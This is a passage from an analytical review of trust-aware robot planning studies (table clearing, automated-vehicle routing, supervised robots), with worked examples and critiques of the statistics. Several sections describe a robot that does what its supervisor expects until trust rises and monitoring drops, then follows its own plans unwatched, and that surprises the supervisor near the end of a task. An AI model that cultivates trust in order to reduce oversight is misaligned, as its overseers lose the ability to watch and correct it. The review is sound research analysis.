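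The order of the objects is another problem. Ten of these people worked with the myopic robot, which took the glass first and the can second. The other ten worked with the trust-POMDP robot, which normally took the three bottles, then the can, then the glass. Almost all the early successes with the can therefore came from the first group, and almost all the late ones from the second. People in the first group had also just seen the robot reach for the glass, which may have changed how they reacted to the can. The policy computed from the refitted dynamics has the robot take the can after a single bottle, which neither group would normally have seen. Chen and colleagues illustrated this policy with a sample run but did not test it on new participants.

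Other models include the primacy effect from the start. Guo and Yang's model keeps running totals of a person's good and bad experiences, so each new event changes trust less as the totals grow.

### From videos to a real robot

Chen and colleagues used the same parameters when they tested the policy with a real robot, so the robot planned with trust dynamics learned from people watching videos. Online, participants clicked to intervene and then watched a video of the intervention. In the laboratory, they had to press a button to stop the arm and then remove the object themselves. The extra effort might make people less willing to intervene, but seeing a real glass in the robot's grip might make them more willing.

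The online participants also had little to lose. They received a dollar for finishing the study and lost only points if a glass broke. Under Lee and See's definition, trust matters when a person is vulnerable, so the videos may have called for little trust. Some other studies of trust dynamics give participants more of a stake. Guo and Yang's data come from an experiment that paid $10 plus a bonus of up to $5 to encourage good performance.

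### Fitting the model to one person

All the coefficients describe an average participant, who may not resemble any real one. If half of the participants gained a full point of trust from each success and the other half gained none, the fitted model would predict a gain of half a point for everyone. Chen and colleagues attribute the low log-likelihoods of both models to large differences between people, and suggest that one that adapts to different types of people would be more appropriate.

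Xu had already fitted OPTIMo separately to each participant. Guo and Yang tested a personalized model on 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detector was right 70% to 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model started from what was typical of the other 38, then adjusted to that person's first ten ratings and one rating every ten trials after that.

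Guo and Yang's model predicted trust on a scale from 0 to 1 with a root mean square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison is unfair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang had to remove the part of it that learns from the operator's behaviour. But they tested their own model on people whose data had not shaped its starting assumptions, which Chen and colleagues did not do with theirs.

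Accuracy depended on how often people reported their trust. The error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Increasing the number of initial training ratings from five to forty helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. A robot clearing a table has only five steps with each person and gets no ratings, so it would have to learn about an individual from five choices. Three of those choices involve bottles and would reveal little about the individual, because almost everyone should react to them similarly.

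Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, went further by using estimates for each person in planning. Their 45 participants searched 100 simulated houses with a drone, which advised them whether to enter each house directly or send in an armoured vehicle first. Entering directly was faster, but a simulated soldier lost health if there was a threat inside. After each house, participants rated their trust on a 100-point slider, and the program updated four numbers for that person. Two described their initial trust and two described how strongly they reacted to good and bad advice. The drone used these numbers to plan its next recommendation.

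The predictions had an error of 0.127, or about 13 points on the slider. Since the program received a rating after every house, it could plan with an ordinary MDP, with its estimate of trust as the state. All the participants worked with this personalized drone, so we can't know from this experiment whether they would have done worse with one that used average numbers.

### Types of people

Learning which of a few types a person belongs to should take less data than fitting a model to them from scratch. Guo and Yang found three types, as did Bhat and colleagues. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" follows the robot's performance and settles over time. The trust of "oscillators" swings up and down, and "disbelievers" have low trust throughout. In Guo and Yang's data, four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

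These types partly reflect the model's errors, because both studies grouped people by the size of the prediction errors as well as by average trust. An oscillator is by definition someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Identifying a person as an oscillator therefore gives a planner reason to be less confident in its prediction, but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The method fits the parameters of a trust model to each person, groups people with similar parameters, and computes a weighted average of the parameters in each group. A robot can then use a group's average to predict the trust of anyone it assigns to that group.

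Researchers have not settled how many groups there are. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) divides 138 participants into two groups, but describes that sample size as limited for the purpose. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) notes that most studies of this kind used automation that was more than 70% reliable, so people may fall into different groups when a robot fails more often.

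Knowing a person's type before starting might help a robot even in a five-step task. Bhat and colleagues found that disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two types and were less extroverted than oscillators. But they compared many traits in only 45 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Learning without a questionnaire

Chen and colleagues note that giving people a questionnaire after every action may become impractical in larger tasks. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a model of trust to pooled data from 16 people without using any ratings. In 60 online trials, participants either let a robot deliver medicine in a hospital by itself or steered it themselves. Trust in the model is either high or low. The researchers estimated how it changes, and the chance of each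 choice, from the participants' choices, the results and the robot's messages after failures.

When their trust was high, people let the robot make all simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones by itself. When their trust was low, they did so about half the time. A successful delivery moved low trust to high 21% of the time, and a failure moved high trust to low between 12% and 33% of the time, depending on what the robot told the person afterwards. Participants rated their trust after each trial, but Mangalindan and colleagues used these ratings only as a check, and report that the model's estimates correspond to them. They present the model as groundwork for planning and did not build a planner.

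One of their estimates conflicts with the table-clearing data. In their model, people with high trust who steered the robot themselves dropped to low trust 86% of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues found little change in trust after an intervention. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that steering the robot lowers trust further. But people in the high-trust state hardly ever chose to steer, so the estimate is based on few cases. The model also has only two levels of trust, so it cannot represent a small decline.

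Trust is also hard to separate from other motives when choices are the only evidence. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. A success earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, so letting the robot deliver by itself earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it earned a guaranteed 30. Participants who cared only about these points should have steered every time once they knew how reliable the robot was, and the model would have classed that choice as low trust.

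Body language could provide more evidence. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses data on how people and the robot behave to train a model that predicts which robot movements people prefer, which it treats as a sign of trust. The aim is to adjust settings such as the robot's speed and distance from the person without asking for feedback. The most informative signals differed between participants, so this approach would also need to adapt to individuals. The researchers have not yet tested a version that adapts this way while the robot is working.

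## Does building trust first improve the team's result?

In the table-clearing task, building trust first did improve the team's result. Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP robot with the myopic robot twice, once online and once with a real arm. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points both times. It is less clear which part of the method caused the improvement, because the experiments included only these two robots.

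### The two experiments

Both robots planned for the highest total score, but the myopic robot used the trust-free decision model. It took the glass first, then the can, then the three bottles. The trust-POMDP robot normally took the bottles first, then the can, then the glass, but it could change this order if the person's responses changed its estimate of their trust.

For the online experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 208 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them a dollar each. They excluded seven who failed an attention check or had incomplete data. Participants watched videos and chose whether to intervene, as in the data collection for the model. Each person worked with only one of the robots, so that experience with one could not affect how they treated the other.

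The laboratory experiment had 20 participants from the researchers' university, who received $10 each.

The robot succeeded with every object in both experiments. An intervention therefore only lost the points for that object, and someone who trusted the robot blindly would have earned the maximum score of 8. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the experiments could not have detected harm from too much trust.

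| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the trust-POMDP robot | 101 | 10 |
| Participants with the myopic robot | 100 | 10 |
| Test of the difference in score | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (d) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Fall in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who worked with the trust-POMDP robot would outscore a randomly chosen participant who worked with the myopic robot about 61% of the time online and 86% of the time in the laboratory.

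The percentage falls in interventions are relative to the myopic robot's rate. With ten people in each laboratory group, the only whole numbers that give a 71% fall on the glass are seven interventions with the myopic robot and two with the trust-POMDP robot. The five fewer interventions account for an average gain of 1.5 points per team. On its own, the difference between seven and two would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.07 in an exact test). The difference in total score, which also counts the can and the bottles, is clearly significant.

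A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the effect size. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 0.5 to 2.5 in the laboratory, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 online. One group of ten could also easily have started out more trusting than the other by chance, and the test does not adjust for that.

Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller online effect to some online participants not paying full attention and to all of them watching videos instead of a real robot. Both reasons are plausible, but the two experiments also drew on different groups of people and differed in how much effort it took to intervene, so we can't tell from the data which difference mattered.

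### Where the extra points come from

A smaller version of the task shows why the order matters. Suppose there are three bottles and the glass, the robot never fails, and later points count in full, so the best possible score is 6. The other made-up numbers are the same as in the earlier planning example. The person is equally likely to have low trust, putting the robot's chance of success at 0.7, or high trust, putting it at 0.9. Each success they watch has a 30% chance of raising low trust to high.

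The table gives the average score for each position of the glass in the order. (Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

| When the robot takes the glass | Chance the person lets it | Points from the glass | Points from the bottles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 1.82 | 2.09 | 3.90 |
| Second | 66% | 1.97 | 2.08 | 4.05 |
| Third | 70% | 2.09 | 2.08 | 4.17 |
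| Last | 73% | 2.19 | 2.08 | 4.27 |

Taking the bottles first earns 4.27 points, compared with 3.90 for taking the glass first. The whole gain comes from the glass. The bottles earn almost the same in every order because trust has very little effect on whether people let the robot take them.

Each bottle has a 20% chance of moving a low-trust person to high trust, since the person lets the robot take it 67% of the time and the success then raises their trust 30% of the time. After three bottles, the probability that the person has low trust drops from 50% to 26%. Someone who started with low trust is by then 60% likely to let the robot take the glass, up from 35%. Someone who started with high trust earns the same number of points whatever order the robot takes the objects in.

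The bottles are useful for building trust because even distrustful people usually let the robot take them. A success with the glass would raise trust just as much in this example, but 65% of low-trust people would stop the robot before it could succeed.

Adding the can makes the example match the real task. The trust-POMDP robot's usual order then earns 5.81 points out of 8, and the myopic robot's order earns 5.29.

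The gain depends on how easily trust rises. With three bottles and the glass, the gain is 0.36 points if each success has a 30% chance of raising trust from low to high, but only 0.14 if the chance is 10%. If successes had no effect on trust, the order would make no difference. Soh and colleagues found that trust carries over less well from easy tasks to hard ones, which would also make the gain smaller.

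### Average trust was about the same

Participants' trust, measured by Muir's questionnaire, rose during the task with both robots. In a preprint of the longer article, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the two groups. This is awkward for a method that is supposed to work by building trust, particularly since people intervened less with the trust-POMDP robot and so saw it succeed more often.

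Chen and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: early successes raise trust more than later ones. People stopped the myopic robot more often at the start, but those who let it take the glass or the can gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed early. These effects may have cancelled out on average.

There may be a simpler explanation. In the example with three bottles and the glass, the probability that the person has high trust changes as follows:

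| | At the start | After 1 object | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles first | 50% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Glass first | 50% | 55% | 64% | 71% | 77% |

Both orders end with the same chance of high trust, and along the way they never differ by more than five percentage points. The final figures match exactly only because trust never falls in the example and an early success counts for no more than a late one. But when the robot reaches for the glass, the person has a 74% chance of high trust if the bottles came first and a 50% chance otherwise. The trust-POMDP robot only needs to wait until trust has risen before reaching for the glass; it doesn't need to build more trust than the myopic robot.

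So the questionnaire results are compatible with the model, even without the special effect of early successes. They don't prove that the two robots produced equal trust, because a small difference could easily go undetected among 20 people.

In other tasks, planning with trust has raised average trust as well as performance. *When To Seek Help* (2024) compares a trust-aware policy with one that ignores trust, for a robot that works under a human supervisor and can ask for help. The trust-aware policy improved the team's performance, and participants gave the robot an average of 50.7 on a 40-question trust survey afterwards, compared with 44.9 under the other policy (p = 0.034). The average before the experiment was 44, and the rise to 50.7 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The policy that ignored trust had no detectable effect on trust scores.

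The table-clearing results don't show whether people intervened less because they trusted the robot. The myopic robot always reached for the glass at the first step, while the trust-POMDP robot usually did so at the fifth. By then, some people may have been bored or used to letting the robot carry on. Online participants in particular had little reason to stay alert, because they received a dollar whatever their score.

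People who reported more trust intervened less, mostly at the glass, which supports the trust explanation. But trust also rose as the task went on, so these data cannot fully separate the effects of trust and time. A better test would include people who reached the glass equally late without having seen the robot succeed. The distinction matters for the claim that a robot needs a model of trust, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the table cleared, since the score improves either way.

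### The missing comparison

The trust-POMDP robot had two advantages over the myopic robot. In planning, it took into account that a success makes people less likely to intervene later, and it kept estimating the individual person's trust so that it could change the order in which it took the objects if necessary. The experiments can't show how much each contributed. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have needed a third robot that always took the bottles, then the can, then the glass, whatever the person did.

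I suspect a fixed order would have done nearly as well, and the structure of the task gives some reason to think so.

In the example with three bottles and the glass, taking the bottles first is at least as good as any other order at every level of trust, so nothing the robot learns about the person would change its plan.

In the actual task, discounting makes it slightly better for the robot to take the glass early if the person is trusting. For someone who never intervenes, the myopic order earns only 0.10 more discounted points, and the two orders earn the same number of undiscounted points. Estimating trust during the task should be more useful when the robot may fail, because the team can then lose points if the person trusts it too much. Chen and colleagues show a sample run for the trust-POMDP robot but do not report how often it departed from its usual order.

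The experiments therefore support planning around trust more strongly than they support estimating it during the task. Even a fixed order has to be chosen from the twenty possible orders, and the fitted model is one way to choose it. A designer might also have chosen the same order using a rule of thumb, such as starting with whatever would do the least damage if dropped.

A robot that only tried to maximize trust would be another useful comparison. In their conference paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would behave much like the trust-POMDP robot in this task, and that their samples were too small to reveal a difference. They instead compared the two in 10,000 simulated runs, and the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher (F(1,9998) = 26.03, p < 0.001).

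If the runs were split equally, the effect size is only about 0.1, which is statistically significant because there were so many runs. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The simulation also favours the trust-POMDP robot, because the simulated people behave according to the model that the robot used to plan for the highest score.

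### Later studies

No one seems to have independently replicated the table-clearing experiments with new participants. The closest work is a simulation in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023), which used the original researchers' code. Soh was one of those researchers. Zhang and Soh replaced the fitted model of the person with a language model, which used a description of the task and the events so far to predict whether the person would intervene. A planner used these predictions to choose the next object.

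Over 10,000 simulated runs, the best version of this planner matched the trust-POMDP, averaging 6.17 points out of 8, with the simulated person intervening on the glass 35% of the time. A version that asked the language model what the person would do, but not about the person's trust, averaged 6.14. A planner can therefore do about as well with these simulated people without treating trust as a hidden number. The comparison did not include a myopic robot, so it does not show how many of the 6.17 points came from planning around trust.

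Zhang and Soh also ran a new experiment in which 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing them kitchen utensils. The plan based on the language model's predictions averaged −1.88 points, compared with −4.24 for a plan that ignored trust (p = 0.042). This is further evidence from real people that planning around trust can help, but here the robot scored better by lowering trust, because it could not pass a knife safely.

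Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, made some of the comparisons missing from the table-clearing study. They recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot through ten rounds of jobs such as fetching coffee. In each round, participants chose between watching the robot and earning extra points by labelling images. The robot's map differed from theirs, so the robot's best route could look like a mistake to them.

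In one group, the robot always took the route the person expected. In another, it always took its own best route, and in a third, it chose between the two at random. The trust-aware robot took the expected route while the person's trust was in the lower half of the scale and its own route once trust was higher.

Teams with the trust-aware robot had significantly lower total costs, counting both the route and the time spent watching, than teams whose robot always took the expected route. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the final round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random robot and 0.39 with the robot that always took its own route. The random robot used the same two kinds of route as the trust-aware robot, so the difference in trust suggests that trust depends on when the robot uses each kind.

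Zahedi and colleagues excluded anyone who watched the robot in three or fewer rounds, because they judged that these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. The degrees of freedom in one of their tests imply that this removed 15 of the 44 people in the trust-aware and random groups. How often people watched may have depended on which robot they had, so the exclusions could have made the remaining groups less comparable.

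The trust-aware robot also read the person's trust from Muir's questionnaire after every round, so the experiment did not test whether a robot can infer trust from behaviour well enough to benefit from it. It did not include a robot that followed a fixed schedule without measuring trust, taking the expected route for the first few rounds and its own route after that.

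## How much efficiency does the robot give up to build trust?

A robot that builds trust can lose efficiency by collecting a large reward later than it could have, doing extra work such as driving further, or permanently giving up a reward. In the table-clearing task, building trust only delays a reward, which is why the trust-POMDP robot lost so little efficiency. When planning routes for automated cars or jobs for supervised robots, building trust can require longer drives or less efficient plans. Whether it is worthwhile in those settings depends heavily on how much work the robot has left.

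### The cost of waiting

The robot clears the same five objects in any order, so if the person never intervenes, it loses only 0.10 points through discounting by leaving the glass until last. A discount factor can also represent the chance that the job continues after each step, so the robot's factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of interruption after each step. If somebody needed the table and the work stopped after four objects, a robot that had left the glass until last would never clear it and would lose 3 points, while one that had started with the glass would lose 1.

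The earlier example with one bottle and the glass shows roughly how much risk of interruption the robot can accept. If the person is equally likely to have low or high trust, taking the bottle first is better when the chance of an interruption after the first object is below about 12%. Above that, the robot should take the glass first.

A robot that fails on purpose also permanently gives up points, but it does so to lower trust. To raise trust, robots more commonly do extra work.

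### Planning a route around the driver's trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Toyota adapted the trust-POMDP to a car that drives itself while a person sits ready to take over (*Trust-Based Route Planning for Automated Vehicles*, 2021). The car has to get from A to K on a map of eleven locations, and each stretch of road has at most one incident: a pedestrian crossing, a stopped truck blocking the lane, or an oncoming truck in the next lane.

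The car observes its location and the incident on the next road segment. The driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is the hidden part of the state. At each junction the car chooses a road, and a human decision model predicts whether the driver will take over. The rewards follow the same pattern as in the table task.

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver stays put, car copes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
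| Driver stays put, car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty segment earns 5 points. Taking over earns nothing because the researchers wanted the driver to be free to read or use a phone.

To fit the model, Sheng and colleagues recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person watched videos of nine simulated incidents, three of each kind in random order, decided each time whether to take over, and then answered Muir's four questions. The university's ethics board restricted the videos, so none showed a crash or a near miss. The data therefore don't show how trust changes after a failure, and the planner assumes that the car always copes, so it treats no level of trust as too high.

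The trust-based decision model fitted people's choices much better than the trust-free one, with a log-likelihood of −359.37 against −446.83. The gap of 87, compared with 3 in the table-clearing study, is too large to come from a few extra parameters. If the scores cover all 900 choices, the trust-based model gave a typical choice a probability of 67% and the trust-free model gave it 61%. As in the table-clearing study, though, the gap may partly reflect lasting differences between people.

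The planner then produced one route using each decision model.

| Segment | Trust-based route (A-D-G-J-K) | Trust-free route (A-C-E-H-K) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Oncoming truck | Pedestrian |
| Second | Empty | Empty |
| Third | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| Fourth | Pedestrian | Oncoming truck |

The two routes have the same four segments, but with the truck and the pedestrian swapped. Either route earns 11 points if the driver never takes over. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2022), the longer version of the study, uses a discount factor of 1, so later rewards count in full. The trust-based route could be less efficient only if it were longer, and these rewards don't include distance.

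This also means that a planner that ignores trust should score the two routes equally. In its model, the chance of a takeover at the pedestrian is the same whether the pedestrian comes first or last, so without discounting the totals are equal. The trust-free route is therefore one of at least two that tie for best, and it begins with the incident that worries drivers most. The trust-based route would probably have had a smaller advantage over a tied route that began with a less worrying incident.

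### What the drivers did

Sheng and colleagues tested the routes on 22 people, 11 per route, in a driving simulator that tilts and turns like a real car. Those on the trust-based route earned significantly more points (F(1,20) = 9.14, p ≈ 0.007). The effect size was about 1.3 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.2). The trust-based group also gave more favourable answers to most survey questions afterwards, though both groups were fairly neutral about whether their route was dangerous.

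Nobody took over at the oncoming truck, so every driver earned at least 6 of the 11 points, and the whole difference comes from the pedestrian and the obstacle. The decision model did not predict this because, like the table-clearing model, it caps the chance of a driver not taking over for 1 point at 73%. If that cap were right, the chance that none of the 22 drivers would take over would be about one in a thousand. The planner therefore used too low a probability of drivers not taking over at easy incidents.

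Drivers reported their trust during the trip by pressing buttons on the steering wheel, and trust was generally higher on the trust-based route. On that route, average trust rose as the car passed the truck and rose again on the empty road. It fell when the car changed lanes around the obstacle, and fell further when the car stopped for the pedestrian. On the trust-free route, trust dropped sharply at the pedestrian and then rose slowly for the rest of the trip, even past the obstacle.

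The falls in trust are surprising because the autopilot could handle all of these incidents. In the dynamics learned online, trust tends to rise when people leave the autopilot in control and tends to stay level or fall when they take over. Takeovers could explain part of the fall, since they were most common at the pedestrian and the averages include drivers who took over. But people on the trust-based route took over less often, and their trust still fell at both of the harder incidents. Sheng and colleagues suggest that riskier incidents lower trust even without a takeover. The timing of the questions may also matter, since online participants answered after they had seen the incident end well, whereas the drivers reported their trust periodically, possibly while the car was still approaching a pedestrian.

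The obstacle lowered average trust on one route and raised it on the other. This does not rule out the model, because its linear formula for trust can represent an event that lowers high trust and raises low trust. But it suggests that handling a difficult incident successfully may add little to the trust of someone who already trusts the car, and may even reduce it. The car used the truck and the empty road to build trust, which led to fewer takeovers later in the same trip. The driver had lost some of that trust by arrival.

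### How far out of the way?

In the 2022 version, Sheng and colleagues treat distance and trust as separate objectives and calculate the trade-off between them. They also consider energy use and the original points. They measure trust as either its average along the route or its level on arrival.

For each pair of objectives, a program gives one of them a weight between 0 and 1 and the other the remaining weight, finds the best policy, and repeats this in steps of 0.01. The resulting policies are Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Plotted together, they form a trade-off curve. For distance and trust on arrival, the curve includes these three routes:

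| What the planner values | Route |
|---|---|
| Distance only | A-C-E-I-K (the shortest) |
| Both, with equal weights | A-B-E-I-K |
| Trust on arrival only | A-D-F-H-K (longer) |

The shortest route begins on the segment with the pedestrian. The route with the highest predicted trust on arrival begins and ends on segments with an oncoming truck, the incident that bothered drivers least.

The map measures distance in units of ten miles and trust runs from 1 to 7, so with equal weights the planner will drive up to ten miles further to raise trust by one level. It chooses A-B-E-I-K, so that route must gain at least one level for every ten miles it adds to the shortest route. Switching to A-D-F-H-K would gain at most one more level for each further ten miles. In the model, the first part of the detour therefore raises trust at least as much per mile as the rest. Few real drivers would probably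 accept ten extra miles in return for a one-point rise in how they rate their trust in the car on a questionnaire.

A trust-building route can make up for some of the energy used on its extra distance if the driver takes over less often. Sheng and colleagues assume that manual driving uses 1.25 times as much energy as automated driving. At that ratio, the long route uses less energy only if it is less than 25% longer, even if the driver would have driven all of the short route by hand and none of the long one. With a more realistic number of takeovers, the limit is lower.

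All of these figures are predictions from the learned dynamics. The 22 drivers took only the two original routes, so nobody has checked whether people who follow A-D-F-H-K arrive with more trust. The unexpected falls in trust in the simulator are a reason for caution about the size of the predicted gain, but they are consistent with the planner's prediction that ending a trip with a pedestrian is unlikely to leave a driver confident.

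### Paying for a supervisor's trust

The trust-aware robot of Zahedi and colleagues does one job after another for a supervisor. It has to choose between efficient plans that may surprise the supervisor and less efficient ones that the supervisor expects.

In one example, a rover on Mars works for an astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples at the same time, but the astronaut thinks it has to empty its store before it picks up another sample, so the plan the astronaut expects includes unnecessary steps. For each job, the rover can follow the expected plan, its own most efficient plan, or a compromise between them.

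In the model, an efficient plan also counts as expected if the robot explains enough to make it look sensible, though explaining reduces the efficiency. A rover that could tell the astronaut about its store might not need the detour. Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether people trust a plan they expected from the start more than one they accept after an explanation, and the experiment used no explanations.

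How much a surprising plan costs depends on whether anybody is watching. In the model, the supervisor watches each job with a probability that depends only on their current level of trust. For the rover, the supervisor watches every job at the lowest of four levels and 74%, 49% and 24% of jobs at the next three. What happens to trust afterwards depends on the plan:

- After an expected plan, trust rises by one level, unless it is already at the top.
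- After a surprising plan that nobody watched, trust also rises by one level, because the supervisor sees only that the robot finished the job.
- After a surprising plan that the supervisor watched, trust stays the same or falls by one level. The more surprising the plan, the more likely a fall, and in the worked examples the robot's own plan always causes one.

A supervisor who sees a surprising plan may also stop it. The robot has then wasted its work so far and incurs a further penalty for leaving the job unfinished.

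The planner looks for the policy with the lowest total cost over a long series of jobs. Its states are the four levels of trust, and its actions are the kinds of plan. At low trust, a surprising plan is risky because the supervisor will probably be watching. The plan the supervisor expects has a higher cost, but it moves them towards the levels of trust where they rarely watch and the robot can usually follow its own plan undisturbed. The rover's best policy is to use the plan the astronaut expects at the lowest three levels and its own plan at the top level. Starting from the lowest level, this policy has an expected discounted cost of 179, compared with 416 for always doing what the astronaut expects.

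This model is an ordinary MDP, not a trust-POMDP, because it assumes the robot knows how much the supervisor trusts it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could tell the robot its trust level directly or answer questions. They name a version with hidden trust as the natural next step.

### The supervision experiment

In Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, 24 of the 79 participants worked with the trust-aware robot. The rest worked with a robot that always took the expected route (18 participants), always took its own route (17) or chose at random (20). Most participants were computer science or engineering students, and they received $10 plus a small bonus based on their points.

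In each of the ten rounds, a participant earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal. Labelling images instead of watching earned another 100, but if the robot then failed, the participant lost 200. Stopping a robot that seemed to be going wrong earned 50. To maximize their points, participants should stop watching once they think the robot has more than a 60% chance of succeeding by itself. The robot's own routes always worked, so participants would have earned the most by never watching.

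That was hard to see from the participants' maps. On three of the four maps, the robot's own route appeared to be impossible, and on the fourth it looked longer than necessary. Each level of trust came with its own task, and these were the robot's costs:

| Trust at the start of the round (0 to 1) | Expected route | Robot's own route | Extra cost of the expected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
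| 0.25 to 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Above 0.75 | 500 | 19 | 481 |

The trust-aware robot switched to its own route when a participant's trust reached the third level, so it could give up as little as 8 to raise trust from the lowest level to that point. It then saved 481 in every round at the top trust level, compared with a robot that kept doing what the participant expected.

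The saving is so large mainly because of how Zahedi and colleagues matched tasks to trust levels. The expected route costs little extra at low trust, when the robot needs to take it, and far more at high trust, when it doesn't. The robot that always took the expected route did worse when it was trusted, because high trust brought it the task that cost 500. If a robot did the same job every day, its costs would not change with trust in this way.

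Total cost, which combines the route with the minutes spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the robot that always took the expected route. The reported test gives t = 9.63, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. Total cost could not exceed about 5,030 (ten rounds at a cost of 500, plus half an hour of watching), so the standard deviation of 4,045 reported for the second group is impossible. Other tests in the article imply that 28 people remained in these two groups after exclusions. With that many people, the reported means and standard deviations would give a t of only about 3. The direction of the difference is hardly in doubt, because it follows from the table above, but its size is uncertain.

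Finding out whether building trust saves anything overall would require comparing the trust-aware robot's costs with those of the robot that always took its own route. Zahedi and colleagues compare these two robots only on trust, where the trust-aware robot did much better. On cost, they compare the trust-aware robot only with the other two. Their results show that a robot can save a great deal by no longer doing what people expect once they trust it, but not how much it gains by doing what they expect in the first place.

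The participants' behaviour supports the idea that trust reduces watching. Using data from the other three groups, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that people watched 72% of rounds at the lowest level of trust, 64% at the second, 52% at the third and 23% at the top. Most of the reduction comes between the third level and the top. With these probabilities, the planner chose the same policy as before.

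The same estimates suggest that the robot may have given up nothing by building trust early. At the lowest trust level, its own route costs 6 but has a 72% chance of being watched, while the route the human expects costs 8. If being stopped costs more than about 9 in total, the expected route is already the cheaper choice for that round alone. At the second level, the break-even point is about 15. The robot needs to plan ahead to favor the expected route only when being stopped costs less than the break-even point.

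### When the investment pays

In a simplified version of the supervised robot, with made-up numbers, the robot chooses between the plan its supervisor expects and its own plan. A supervisor with low trust watches 80% of jobs, and one with high trust watches 10%. The expected plan has a cost of 10 and leaves trust high for the next job. The robot's own plan has a cost of 4 and also leaves trust high if nobody is watching. If the supervisor is watching, they stop the robot, which brings the total cost to 8 and leaves trust low.

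With a distrustful supervisor, the robot's own plan has an average cost of 7.2, so the expected plan adds 2.8 now. The table shows the average total cost of all remaining jobs, assuming the robot makes the best choices afterwards.

| Jobs left | Expected plan now | Own plan now | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.2 | Own plan |
| 2 | 14.4 | 13.8 | Own plan |
| 3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | Expected plan |
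| 5 | 28.9 | 30.1 | Expected plan |
| 10 | 53.4 | 54.7 | Expected plan |

The robot should build trust when three or more jobs are left, but not when only one or two are, because it then has too few jobs to make up the 2.8 it gives up.

Over ten jobs, the best policy has an average cost of 53.4, compared with 100 for a robot that always follows the expected plan and 59.4 for one that always follows its own plan. Planning around trust lowers the cost by 47% relative to the first robot but only 10% relative to the second, which is why the missing comparison in the supervision experiment matters so much.

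The robot has less to gain from building trust with people who already trust it. If trust is high, the robot's own plan has an average cost of 4.4 and leaves trust high 90% of the time. Accepting a cost of 10 to remove the remaining 10% risk is never worthwhile in this example, however many jobs are left. The trust-POMDP robot at the table has a similar reason to reach for the glass early when it is nearly sure the person trusts it.

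The penalty for being stopped has the largest effect. If it is 10 instead of 8, building trust is worthwhile with only two jobs left. If it is 7, four jobs must remain. Above 11.5, the expected plan is better even for a single job, so the robot builds trust by avoiding interruptions and gives up no efficiency. At 6.25 or below, the robot should never give up efficiency to build trust, because the penalty is too small to be worth avoiding.

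These results also depend on Zahedi and colleagues' assumption that the expected plan always raises trust. If it did so only half the time in this example, and nothing else changed, the robot would never recover the efficiency it gave up, however many jobs it did. Real people may gain trust even less often. In the hospital delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, a successful delivery moved people from low trust to high only 21% of the time.

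### Near the end of a task

Trust is valuable to the robot only because it makes later jobs more efficient, so its value shrinks as fewer jobs remain and reaches zero at the last one. The robot should then choose the most efficient plan for that job, counting any interventions. If interventions reduce efficiency a lot, this will still be the plan that people expect, and nobody will notice a change. But a robot that has been careful for weeks may start to surprise its supervisor in the last few jobs if interventions reduce efficiency only slightly.

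The trust-aware robot of Zahedi and colleagues doesn't stop building trust near the end, because its planner assumes that the jobs will go on forever. The planner gives later jobs less weight, which has a similar effect to a constant chance that each job is the last. In the simplified example, the robot should build trust if the discount factor is above two thirds, which corresponds to an average of three jobs. But with a constant chance of stopping, the expected number of remaining jobs never falls. In the last of the participants' ten rounds, the robot would therefore still have taken the less efficient route they expected if they distrusted it, although there was no later round in which to benefit.

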